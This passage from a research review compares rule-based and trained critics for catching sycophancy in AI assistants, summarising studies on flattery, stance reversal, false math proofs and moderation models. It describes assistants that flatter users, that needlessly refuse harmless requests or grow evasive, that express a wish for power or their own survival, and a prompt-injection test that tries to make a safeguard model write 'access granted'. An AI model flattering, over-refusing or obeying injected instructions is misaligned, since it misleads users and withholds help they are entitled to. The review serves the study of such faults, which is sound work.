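OpenAI then trained three assistants, and members of the team judged their answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

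| Assistant trained with | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it measures the assistant's behavior, not the grader's accuracy. The assistant trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The one trained with rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals.

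The advantage over the assistant with no safety training is only 1.3 points, which could be chance given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap was larger on a harder test that used unsafe prompts from real conversations. A separate moderation model found 73.7% of that assistant's answers acceptable, compared with 95.9% for the assistant trained with rules and 99.0% for the one trained on human labels.

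These results apply only partly to sycophancy, because a grader can detect an apology from an answer's text alone, but not a missing courier. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply where quality is subjective, as in essay writing, and suggest using rules for faults that are easy to detect and human preferences for the rest.

### Four rules for the lunch plan

Suppose a developer writes four propositions about answers that assess business plans and sets their weights by hand. The critic then scores three answers. The flattering one is the assistant's original reply about strong margins and a founder's instincts. The blunt one reads: "You forgot the courier, so you lose $1 on every meal. Nobody who makes a mistake like that should run a business." The tactful one praises the menu, explains the loss and advises her not to resign until she has solved it. The numbers below are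 invented, but the arithmetic follows Rule Based Rewards without the five class features.

| Proposition | Weight | Flattering | Blunt | Tactful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a cost that the plan's profit table leaves out | +2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Makes a claim about money that the plan's figures contradict | −3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Praises the user's talent or character | −1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
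| Belittles the user | −1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Score from the rules** | | −3.55 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| **Reward-model score** | | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| **Total reward** | | −0.55 | 1.80 | 3.15 |

The reward model alone would score the flattering answer highest, but adding the rules puts the tactful answer ahead of it. The rules reduce the loss for this pair from 1 + 3.00 − 1.50 = 2.50 to zero, because the tactful answer now leads by far more than 1. The table also shows the developer why the blunt answer lost to the tactful one, which a single score would not.

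The size of the weights matters as much as their signs. If each weight were a tenth as large, the flattering answer would still score higher, 2.65 to 1.67. Mu and colleagues tried two sets of hand-picked weights, one ten times as large as the other, and both generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted weights did.

Now consider a fourth answer:

> The menu is well chosen. Ingredients and packaging cost $5, which leaves $4 of the $9 price. Your profit table doesn't include napkins, so I suggest setting aside $20 a month for them.

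This answer names a missing cost, gives correct figures, and neither praises nor belittles the founder. If the grader gives it 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0, it scores 1.75 under the rules, slightly more than the tactful answer. Yet after reading it, the founder would be as confident as before and would resign.

The obvious repair is to change the first proposition to "names the omission that would most change the user's decision", but the grader could then no longer decide from the answer alone and would have to go through the plan, find the courier's quote and redo the sums. A grader that can do this reliably hardly needs the other three rules to catch the flattery. OpenAI's closest proposition, about a complete and accurate answer, was the hardest for the largest grader, which judged it correctly 82.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% on average.

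### General principles and specific ones

Instead of adding a rule for each gap, the developer could write one broad rule, such as "prefer the answer that serves the user's real interests". *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) tested this approach by trying to discourage an assistant from expressing five traits, such as a desire for power or for its own survival. It compared two constitutions, or sets of written principles. One had four principles for each trait. The other had nine ways of asking which answer was best for humanity, without naming any of the traits.

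The researchers had a model label pairs of answers under each constitution, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. In one comparison, the questions and answers were identical, so only the principles differed. They then gave each reward model about 1,000 questions per trait, each with a harmless answer and a risky one, and counted how often it scored the harmless answer higher.

The general constitution did nearly as well as the specific one on some traits. It did worst on the assistant's insistence on having its own identity, choosing correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suspect that this trait is too weakly connected to the good of humanity. Flattery could have the same problem. Praising one founder's instincts does humanity no obvious harm, so a principle about humanity gives the grader little basis for judging it.

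General principles can also transfer to harmful answers that training did not target. With broad training questions, the general reward model recognised ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. However, of the five model sizes tested, the general constitution worked well only at the largest, 175 billion parameters. That threshold is specific to 2023 models, but broad rules still require a capable grader because they leave more for it to work out.

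An assistant trained using the general reward model, without human labels for helpfulness, eventually became evasive and kept referring people to human experts. A reply that only told the founder to consult an accountant would avoid flattery but fail to inform her about the courier.

Kundu and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection. A broad principle leaves the model to interpret it, and they expect that interpretation to depend on the culture, language and era of the text the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that developers may struggle to detect the resulting bias before they release the system. The phrase "real interests" is just as open to interpretation, so a grader trained on a lot of motivational writing might judge that the founder's real interest is to follow her dream.

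Adding specific principles doesn't always help either. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical selection method to reduce 185 principles to 14, and a list of 58 from Anthropic to 15, which suggests that the principles in long lists overlap a good deal. But a method that keeps the most informative principles could easily drop a rule about missing costs, since few conversations involve a business plan.

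### Extracting rules from preference data

Writing rules takes expertise, and companies already hold large collections of human preferences. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, used a model to turn such preferences into rules. The model, DeepSeek-R1, reads two answers, learns which one was preferred and reasons about why. It then extracts rule-like statements from its own reasoning, and finally merges the duplicates from all the examples. From 256 examples in a dataset called UltraFeedback, this produced 25 rules. A smaller model checks each new answer against every rule, and the reward is

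reward-model score + 10 × (share of rules met) − 7.5,

less a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A person can read the resulting list of 25 rules in two minutes. None of them forbids flattery. The closest are a rule to clear up misunderstandings before offering solutions and a rule to "validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation". The second might well catch the claim about strong margins. It also matched the dataset's preferences more often than any other rule, in 85.5% of the pairs where it favoured one answer. A developer who saw that the list had no rule on flattery could add one, but the same gap would be hard to notice in an ordinary reward model.

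Rules derived from preference data can reproduce the data's faults, even when the rules are easy to read. If raters preferred flattering answers, the model would be asked to explain why those answers were better, and it might write a reasonable-sounding rule about encouraging the user. Someone reading the list of rules would notice the problem only if they suspected that "encouraging" meant flattering.

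The rules improved the trained assistant on some measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected test in which a judge model compares answers, it won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the best assistant trained without the rules won 16.8%. But much of this gain seems to have come from an instruction missing from the published list. The checker counted a rule as met only if the answer was also concise. When Wang and Xiong removed that condition, the win rate fell to 16.5% or lower, depending on how they scaled the rewards. Anyone auditing a rule-based critic therefore needs the checker's full instructions as well as the rules.

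Irrelevant rules also dilute the penalty for flattery, because the checker counts a rule as met if it doesn't apply. Many of the 25 rules concern matters such as translation, code or citations. If the flattering answer to the founder broke only one rule, it would still earn 2.1 from the rules, compared with 2.5 for a perfect answer.

### Choosing the rules for each case

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, address dilution by selecting a few rules for each pair of answers. They compare the usual practice to a judge applying traffic law to a cybercrime case. GPT-4 drafted the safety rules, and an algorithm narrowed them to a varied pool of 100. A large model scores both answers from 0 to 1 under every rule, and the system picks the five rules with the biggest gaps between the two scores, also giving some weight to relevance to the user's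 question. A small model, the rule adapter, learns to predict these five directly, so the system doesn't have to score all 100 each time. The system labels the answer with the higher average score on the five rules as preferred, and an ordinary reward model is trained on these labels.

This reward model scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the right answer in each pair. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and using five random rules gave 93.3%. The safety part has 740 pairs, so the lead over using all the rules is about nine pairs. The gain came mainly from questions that a model should refuse. The selected rules did worse than the full set on harmless questions that contain alarming words, at 93.2% against 95.6%.

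Li and colleagues prove that choosing the rules on which two answers' scores differ most gives the most information about which answer is better. This can hold only if a large gap is a sign that the rule favors the better answer, which may not be true when one answer is flattering. For example, a flattering answer might score 0.1 on accuracy and 1.0 on encouragement, while a blunt one scores 0.9 and 0.1. Encouragement has the larger gap, and if the system selects both rules, it prefers the flattering answer, which averages 0.55 against 0.50. The researchers tested only safety, where rules may conflict less often.

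Rule Based Rewards, AutoRule and the rule adapter differ in how much of the written standard survives in the finished critic.

| Method | Source of the rules | What produces the verdict | To change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Based Rewards | People | Weighted yes/no judgments, plus a reward model | Edit the grader's instructions and refit the weights |
| AutoRule | A model, from preference data | Share of rules met, plus a reward model | Edit the list |
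| Rule adapter | A model, then automatic selection | A reward model trained on rule-based labels | Score the answers again and retrain |

With the rule adapter, a developer can look up which five rules decided a training label, which is more information than usually comes with human labels. But the finished reward model returns a single number for a new answer, without naming any rule.

### What rules save and what they still require

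The strongest practical evidence for rules comes from a mistake OpenAI made with human labels. The first assistant trained on those labels refused every harmless request in the test set. The team discovered this only after the full reinforcement learning run. They traced it to the annotators' instructions, which hadn't said how often the bad examples should include a needless refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with one. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand and retrain, and the 91.7 in the table above comes from this corrected version. A rule against needless refusals lowers the reward for each one as soon as the assistant produces it, whatever the mix of examples.

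Written rules can also expose unintended preferences. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. In a label, this preference looks like any other judgment of quality, but the first person to review a written rule saying "give the US hotline number" would probably reject it. If the critic reads the policy each time it judges an answer, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, a corrected rule takes effect with the next answer.

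Rules also need fewer labels. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers for their rules. When they cut the human safety data to the same number, the assistant trained on it did worse than the one trained with rules, on both safety and needless refusals. The comparison is rough, because different people labelled the two sets.

However, the same text can produce very different verdicts depending on the model. OpenAI gave its propositions to graders of four sizes, whose average accuracy was 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. The questions were yes/no, so the smallest grader did worse than random guessing. A single grader's verdicts may also vary between runs. Wang and Xiong ran their checker 100 times on the same answers, with some randomness in its output, and on average it gave its more common verdict about 83% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%.

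Vague terms in a rule can lead graders to apply it differently. Under a rule against praising the user's talent, one grader might flag "you clearly know your customers" while another might treat it as a comment on the plan. The developer can add examples to settle such cases, but each example makes the critic a little more like one trained on labels.

OpenAI compared its grader's verdicts with the hand labels on the 518 answers to find mistakes, then rewrote the instructions and checked again, often several times for one proposition. A rule-based critic for flattery would need a similar set of labelled answers, even if it didn't train on them.

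## Detection tests on fixed sets of answers

The most direct way to compare a trained critic with a rule-based one is to give both the same labelled answers and count their mistakes. In the closest such comparison for sycophancy, trained classifiers beat prompted language models on average. But they had almost no lead on answers from GPT and Gemini models, and they lost most of their average lead on answers from model families they hadn't trained on. Other tests suggest that the information a critic receives matters at least as much as how its developers built it. All these tests use fixed answers, so they don't show whether an assistant would learn to get around the critic.

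### How the stance-reversal study labelled its answers

Jiang and colleagues labelled 290,460 answers without asking people to judge each one. They chose 600 everyday topics in 12 areas, such as health habits, personal finance and relationships, and asked 17 models whether each topic was good or bad. Each model answered each question 30 times, giving a one-word verdict and then explaining it. If at least 80% of the verdicts agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the model's neutral stance. Otherwise they dropped the topic for that model. About 95% of the 10,200 model-topic pairs met the 80% threshold.

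In a new conversation, the user then stated the opposite preference, for example by saying "I would like to try" the choice the model had called bad. The model answered another 30 times. A model would reverse itself if, for example, it called cleaning up after pets good when asked neutrally but bad once the user had expressed a dislike for it. The reversal rate ranged from 5% of answers for one Gemini model to 56% for a small Mistral model. By subject, it ranged from 7% for environmental topics to 39% for education.

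The researchers told the models not to mention the user or the preference, so a detector couldn't simply rely on phrases such as "your preference is valid". To guard against other easy clues, they used different topics for training and testing.

The 80% threshold still leaves some noise in the labels. If a model calls a choice good in 27 of 30 neutral answers, it would probably call it bad about 10% of the time whatever the user preferred, and the method would count those answers as reversals. For a model that reverses in only 5% of its answers, a sizeable part of the labelled sycophancy could be ordinary variation between answers.

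### Trained detectors against prompted judges

The study compared 14 detectors, each given only the text of the answer. Six were small language models that the researchers trained on labelled answers. The best on average was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model about a twentieth the size of the two prompted judges. Those judges were general chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to label each answer as sycophantic or not, with no training for the task. They are the simplest kind of rule-based critic. The table gives their AUROC in percent, where guessing scores 50, along with that of a simple trained classifier that only counts words and letter sequences.

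| Answers from | RoBERTa-large (trained) | Word counts (trained) | Qwen judge (prompted) | Llama judge (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral models | 88.1 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemma models | 69.4 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen models | 68.6 | 68.1 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT models | 64.9 | 57.1 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini models | 59.7 | 60.6 | 61.7 | 56.6 |
| **Average** | **70.1** | **60.6** | **59.0** | **53.6** |

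RoBERTa-large beat the better judge by 11 points on average, but about nine-tenths of that lead came from the Mistral and Qwen answers. It was only 0.6 points ahead on GPT answers and 2 points behind on Gemini answers, both smaller gaps than the variation between runs. Other trained detectors did slightly better on these two families, but the best scores were only 65.0% and 65.1%. Training didn't guarantee an advantage, since the weakest of the six trained language models averaged 58.8%, slightly below the Qwen judge.

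The Qwen judge did no better than guessing on answers from Qwen models, one of which was the judge model itself. The Llama judge did no better on the same answers, so a model's inability to recognise its own flattery may not explain the Qwen judge's result.

Models that reversed their stance more often were also easier to catch. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such models flatter in a more formulaic way, although their labels may also contain less noise. All the detectors performed close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the study. A critic that works well on a blatantly sycophantic model may therefore be of little use to a developer whose assistant flatters only occasionally.

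### Was the test fair to the judges?

The comparison put the prompted judges at a disadvantage. They were small models from 2024, while some of the answers came from models released in 2026. A developer choosing a judge today would probably pick a much larger one. The judges also did not see the user's question or the model's neutral stance, so they had no information about what the user wanted to hear.

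Suppose an answer begins, "Quitting a job to start a business is good, because it gives you control over your time." No written rule can determine from that sentence alone whether the model is giving its honest view or reversing it. If the judge also had the user's question and the model's neutral stance, the task would be trivial, because the judge would only need to compare the answer's verdict with that stance.

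The trained detectors must have learned indirect signs, and they may have learned to spot unusual opinions. Most models call cleaning up after pets good, so an answer that calls it bad is probably a reversal. A detector could learn from thousands of examples that the less common view is usually the sycophantic one, a hint the judges didn't get. Such a detector would also flag honest but unpopular advice. It's also possible that models argue less convincingly for views they wouldn't normally take, and that the detectors picked up on this. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

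A fairer test would give both kinds of critic the conversation but not the neutral stance. A company could also have the critic resubmit the question to the company's own assistant without the user's preference. This would require at least one extra answer each time, and an outside auditor with only a transcript might not be able to do it.

### Answers from unfamiliar models

New assistants appear every few months, so a critic will soon have to judge models that weren't in its training data. To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller detector, RoBERTa-base, on one family of models at a time and tested it on all five. Its AUROC averaged 66.7% on the family it was trained on and 59.5% on the others. The Qwen judge, which had no training on any family, scored 59.0% in the main test. The two tests used different sets of topics, so the comparison is rough, but most of the advantage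 of training seems to disappear on unfamiliar families.

Detectors transferred better from commercial models to open models than the other way around. Those trained on Gemma or Mistral answers scored 54.4% and 56.1% on GPT answers, while those trained on GPT or Gemini answers reached about 65% on Qwen answers. The researchers suggest that detectors learn more transferable signs from the commercial models' subtler reversals. This is inconvenient for outside auditors, because open models are the ones they can cheaply use to produce training data.

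The study also reports much higher scores for detectors trained on several families together. Detectors trained on two of the three open families and tested on the third reached an AUROC of 87.3%. Training on all nine open models and testing on the five GPT models gave 79.5%, which is 14 points higher than the best detector trained on GPT answers in the main comparison. It would be odd for a detector to do better because it had never seen a GPT answer, so these results may not show that training on several families solves the transfer problem.

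The more likely explanation is that the tests differ. The one-family test used 90 topics per family and equal numbers of each label. The pooled tests had much more varied training data and a different set of test answers. If those answers covered subjects with very different reversal rates, a detector could do better on the test by recognising the subject, for example by scoring answers about education higher than answers about the environment. The rise from 59.5% to 79.5% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of pooling.

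Comparisons within the pooled tests are safer. The researchers' own method encourages the detector to treat answers with the same topic and label alike, whichever model wrote them. It scored 2.3 points higher than simple pooling in one test and 1.2 points higher in the other, gains the researchers call marginal. They ran no prompted judges in the pooled tests, so the higher scores there aren't evidence that training works better than prompting.

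### Detecting sycophancy from a model's internals

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares trained detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger judge. The detectors work on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts these numbers into 65,536 features, most of which are zero for any given text. Some features have recognisable meanings, such as grandiose claims of power.

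Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from invented people who described their backgrounds and political views. It wrote a neutral answer to each question, then rewrote that answer in three increasingly sycophantic steps and in three steps in the opposite direction. The researchers kept only the features that became stronger, on average, at each step. A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, then had to separate the most sycophantic answers, the neutral ones and those that most strongly rejected the user's view.

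The best version of the classifier labelled 98.3% of the answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% when prompted with a definition of sycophancy, and 63.9% when the prompt also included examples. Guessing would give 33%. The classifier also scored between 98.3% and 100% on questions about office life, culture and non-US policy, which were not in its training data.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller judge, rated answers from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy, the answers labeled neutral averaged 6.04, so many of them may have been sycophantic. A judge that called every neutral answer sycophantic and got all the others right would score 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result was close to that, so some of the judgments counted as its mistakes may have been reasonable. Prompted judges also sometimes did well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right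 more than 85% of the time on the cultural questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also much better at ranking answers than at labelling them. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.887 with the intended level of sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect match, but its labels on the original questions were 53.9% correct. This suggests that it could tell more sycophantic answers from less sycophantic ones but used a different cutoff from the researchers. If so, a developer might need labelled answers only to choose a cutoff, which takes far fewer than training a detector.

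The choice of features mattered less than the comparison with the judges suggests. A simpler classifier without the step-by-step selection also reached 98.3% on the original questions, though it fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on the new subjects. Both classifiers had an easier task than the detectors in the stance-reversal study, because Llama had been told to write the test answers at three widely separated levels. Commercial developers also rarely give outsiders access to a model's activations, so a detector that relies on them is of little use outside the company that owns the model.

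### Judges with the correct answer in hand

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested judges in mathematics, where the truth could be established beforehand. They turned problems from 2025 competitions into false statements and asked models to prove them. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. An answer is sycophantic if it gives a "proof" without identifying the statement as false. GPT-5, the best model tested, did this 29% of the time.

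The judge receives the altered statement, the original problem and its solution, along with instructions saying that the altered version is false. It sorts each answer into one of four categories, from a full correction to a sycophantic proof. The researchers labelled 250 answers by hand. GPT-5-mini matched their labels on 92.8% of the answers in single attempts and 95% by majority vote. Two much smaller judges, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, matched the labels on 91.1% and 91.8% in single attempts.

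The smaller two are no bigger than the judges that did little better than guessing in the stance-reversal study. They are newer and reason before answering, which may account for some of the improvement, but they also had an answer key. One of them, Qwen3-4B, did much worse at a related task without a key. It wrote four proofs for each false statement and then chose the best one in a knockout tournament, with no warning that the statement might be false. This reduced the share of sycophantic answers by 5.4 percentage points from 55.6%. Choosing a non-sycophantic proof wherever one existed would have reduced it by about 13 points. The two tasks aren't identical, because in the tournament Qwen3-4B was judging which proof was better, not which was sycophantic.

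The results are good evidence that a prompted judge can score a sycophancy benchmark, but weaker evidence that it could protect a user. A critic given the note "the profit table omits the courier" would easily catch the flattering answer to the founder. But whoever wrote that note already knew about the problem and could have warned her without a critic.

Petrov and colleagues also tried to detect sycophancy by asking the answering models how confident they were. AUROC was at most 75% for the models where this helped, and about 50% for gpt-oss-120b. Two Qwen models were more confident when they gave sycophantic proofs, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were less confident. A rule that flags low confidence would therefore improve detection for some models and worsen it for others. Measures based on the probabilities that Qwen3-4B assigned to its own words did even worse than its stated confidence,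 so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a useful signal.

### A judge for assistants with memory

Most questions that invite flattery have no answer key. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that store facts about a user between conversations. It counts an answer as sycophantic if a stored belief slants it when the question calls for an objective answer. For example, the founder's assistant might remember that she considers accountants timid, and so play down the need for one. The judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, reads the memories, question and answer, and gives a score from 1 to 5, where 3 or more is a failure.

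To check the judge, an annotator scored 50 answers on the same scale. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these counts:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator found it sycophantic | 25 | 6 |
| Annotator found it acceptable | 5 | 14 |

The judge was right about 39 of the 50 answers, or 78%. Flagging every answer would have scored 62%. The judge caught 81% of the sycophantic answers but also flagged 26% of the acceptable ones. Since only 19 answers were acceptable, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 49%.

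People also disagreed about these scores. In a separate set of 40 answers, the average agreement between two people was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with the median human score was 0.66. A median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's scores, so the higher figure doesn't quite mean that the judge was more reliable than a person.

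The judge was better at comparing assistants than at judging single answers. Human raters and the judge ranked eight assistants in much the same order. The correlation between the human ratings and the judge's failure rates was −0.88, negative because better assistants should fail less often. Mistakes on individual answers partly cancel out over 200 questions, so a developer can use the judge to choose between two versions of an assistant even if it makes too many errors to give users reliable warnings.

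The failure rates themselves need more caution. Pulipaka and colleagues collected three answers to each question and counted a failure if the judge flagged any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 26% of acceptable answers and its errors are independent, an assistant that gave three acceptable answers would still fail 60% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, failed 59% of the time. False alarms could explain a substantial part of this, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because five models failed only about 30% of the time on average when the researchers removed the memories.

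### Reading a policy in content moderation

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests critics that read a written policy each time they judge a text. The tests cover content moderation, not sycophancy or manipulation, so they mainly show how well a model can apply written rules in general. The first column gives the share of texts that each model classified correctly under several policies at once. The other two columns give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot.

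| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column look low because a text counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake under any policy. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time under each policy would score 47%.

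The last two rows are the general models OpenAI used to build the safeguard models. Additional training raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%. The gains on the two public datasets were smaller, between 2.5 and 4.2 points. Applying a policy is therefore partly a learned skill, as results from the graders in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards also suggested. Model size made little difference, and the 20b model matched or slightly beat GPT-5 on two of the three tests.

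The table doesn't include a classifier trained only on labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does when it is given only a written policy. OpenAI gives no figures, but the claim is fairly credible because it had little reason to understate its new product's performance.

OpenAI recommends models that read a written policy when a harm is new or changing, when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explanations matter more than speed. It also recommends them for highly nuanced subjects, but says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for "more complex risks", so it is unclear which would suit flattery. A developer can automatically generate hundreds of thousands of labels for stance reversals. To label plans that leave out a courier cost, someone would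 first have to find the omission in each one, so a written rule may be the only practical way to start.

OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of policy-reading critics can contain invented material, including rules that don't match the policy they received. This could mislead a developer who reads the reasoning to find out why the critic flagged an answer.

These critics may also follow instructions hidden in the text they judge. In one OpenAI test, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" when its standing instructions forbade this. The 120b safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b model 51.2%, both less often than the general models they came from. OpenAI ran this test with the models as chat assistants, a use it advises against, so the risk in moderation could be higher or lower. A classifier such as RoBERTa doesn't follow instructions, so this trick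 wouldn't work on it, although other changes of wording might fool it.

### Transfer to other faults

A critic trained on one fault may miss another. Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on new topics and new answering models, but only for stance reversals, not for excessive praise or emotional validation. Bohacek and colleagues tested new subjects, but the sycophantic answers all came from the same rewriting procedure. Neither study shows whether a detector that catches reversals would also flag unearned praise for the founder's instincts.

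None of these tests covers manipulation. A comparable test would need pairs of answers that push the user towards the same conclusion, one by fair means and the other by unfair means. For example, two answers might both urge the founder to see an accountant, one by pointing to the courier's quote and the other by claiming that founders who don't hire accountants always lose their homes. A detector that had only learned which advice was unpopular could not tell them apart, because both give the same advice. The test would also need several kinds of unfair influence, since a detector that recognises fearmongering might miss false reassurance.

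All the critics in these comparisons were scored on labels or numbers, so the results don't show whether a critic that writes comments, as CriticGPT does for code, would point to the right fault.

### False flags when sycophancy is rare

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of its answers to requests for personal guidance. At that rate, a critic that catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has a precision of 44%, meaning that 44% of its flags are correct. Sycophancy is probably rarer across all conversations. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, 300 of 10,000 answers would be sycophantic, and the same critic would raise 240 correct flags and 970 false ones, which lowers its precision to about 20%.

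Even this critic would be better than most of the detectors above. If the scores for sycophantic and sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, 80% recall with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 93%. RoBERTa-large averaged 70.1%, and a detector at that level would have to flag about 54% of the sound answers to catch 80% of the sycophantic ones. The table applies the 3% rate to this detector, to a critic with the PersistBench judge's error rates, and to a critic good enough for half its warnings to be right.

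| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with an AUROC of 70% | 80% | 54% | 240 | about 5,200 | 4% |
| Judge tested by Pulipaka and colleagues | 81% | 26% | 242 | about 2,550 | 9% |
| Critic in the example | 80% | 10% | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| Critic whose warnings are right half the time | 80% | 2.5% | 240 | about 240 | 50% |

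The first detector would do little better than flagging answers at random, which would give a precision of 3%. The judge's figure may be too low, because its false-alarm rate comes from only 19 answers to questions chosen to provoke sycophancy. The judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary requests, such as converting a recipe to metric units.

A second critic can remove many of the false flags. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner reviews. Suppose the critic in the example passes its 1,210 flagged answers to a slower one that catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The second critic would keep 216 of the correct flags and 97 of the false ones, raising precision from 20% to 69%. It would process only 12% of all the answers, but together the critics would miss 84 of the 300 sycophantic ones.

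This calculation assumes that the two critics make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to misread warmth as flattery, the second will confirm many of the first one's false flags. The developer can check this by measuring the second critic's accuracy on answers the first has flagged, instead of on a random sample.

The slower critic can sometimes finish after the user sees the answer. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in parallel in some cases, so users don't have to wait and the company can still step in if it finds a problem. Stepping in later might be too late for dangerous instructions, but the founder doesn't plan to resign until next month, so a warning a minute after the flattering answer could still stop her.

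## Studies of whether preference data favour flattery

Most developers already have one directly trained critic, the reward model that helped train their assistant. According to a well-known argument, they shouldn't rely on it to catch flattery. People often prefer agreeable answers, even wrong ones. A rater who skips the appendix of the lunch plan, for example, may well choose the answer that calls the margins strong. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same preference, so it will give high scores to the flattery it should flag, and an assistant trained on those scores will flatter more.

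Each step of this argument could fail. People may prefer agreement mainly when the user is right, the reward model may learn to reward truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and assistants may already flatter users before preference training.

### What people choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or a better match for the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this model of people's choices:

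probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have it equally. Each α measures how much that feature affects which answer people choose. If two answers differ in only one feature and its α is 0.24, people choose the answer that has more of it 56% of the time.

No single feature moved the probability of an answer being preferred more than roughly 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

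This analysis treats agreement the same way whether the user is right or wrong. Praise for the founder's menu matches her beliefs, but it is also fair. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), at Meta, separated these cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their judge model classifies each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested or something else, then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the human verdict in 92% of the 398 examples checked.

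They applied this judge to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
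| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The first two figures in the last column are close to the 56% implied by the earlier study, although only the earlier study held other features equal. People favour agreement only slightly, and hardly at all in Community Alignment.

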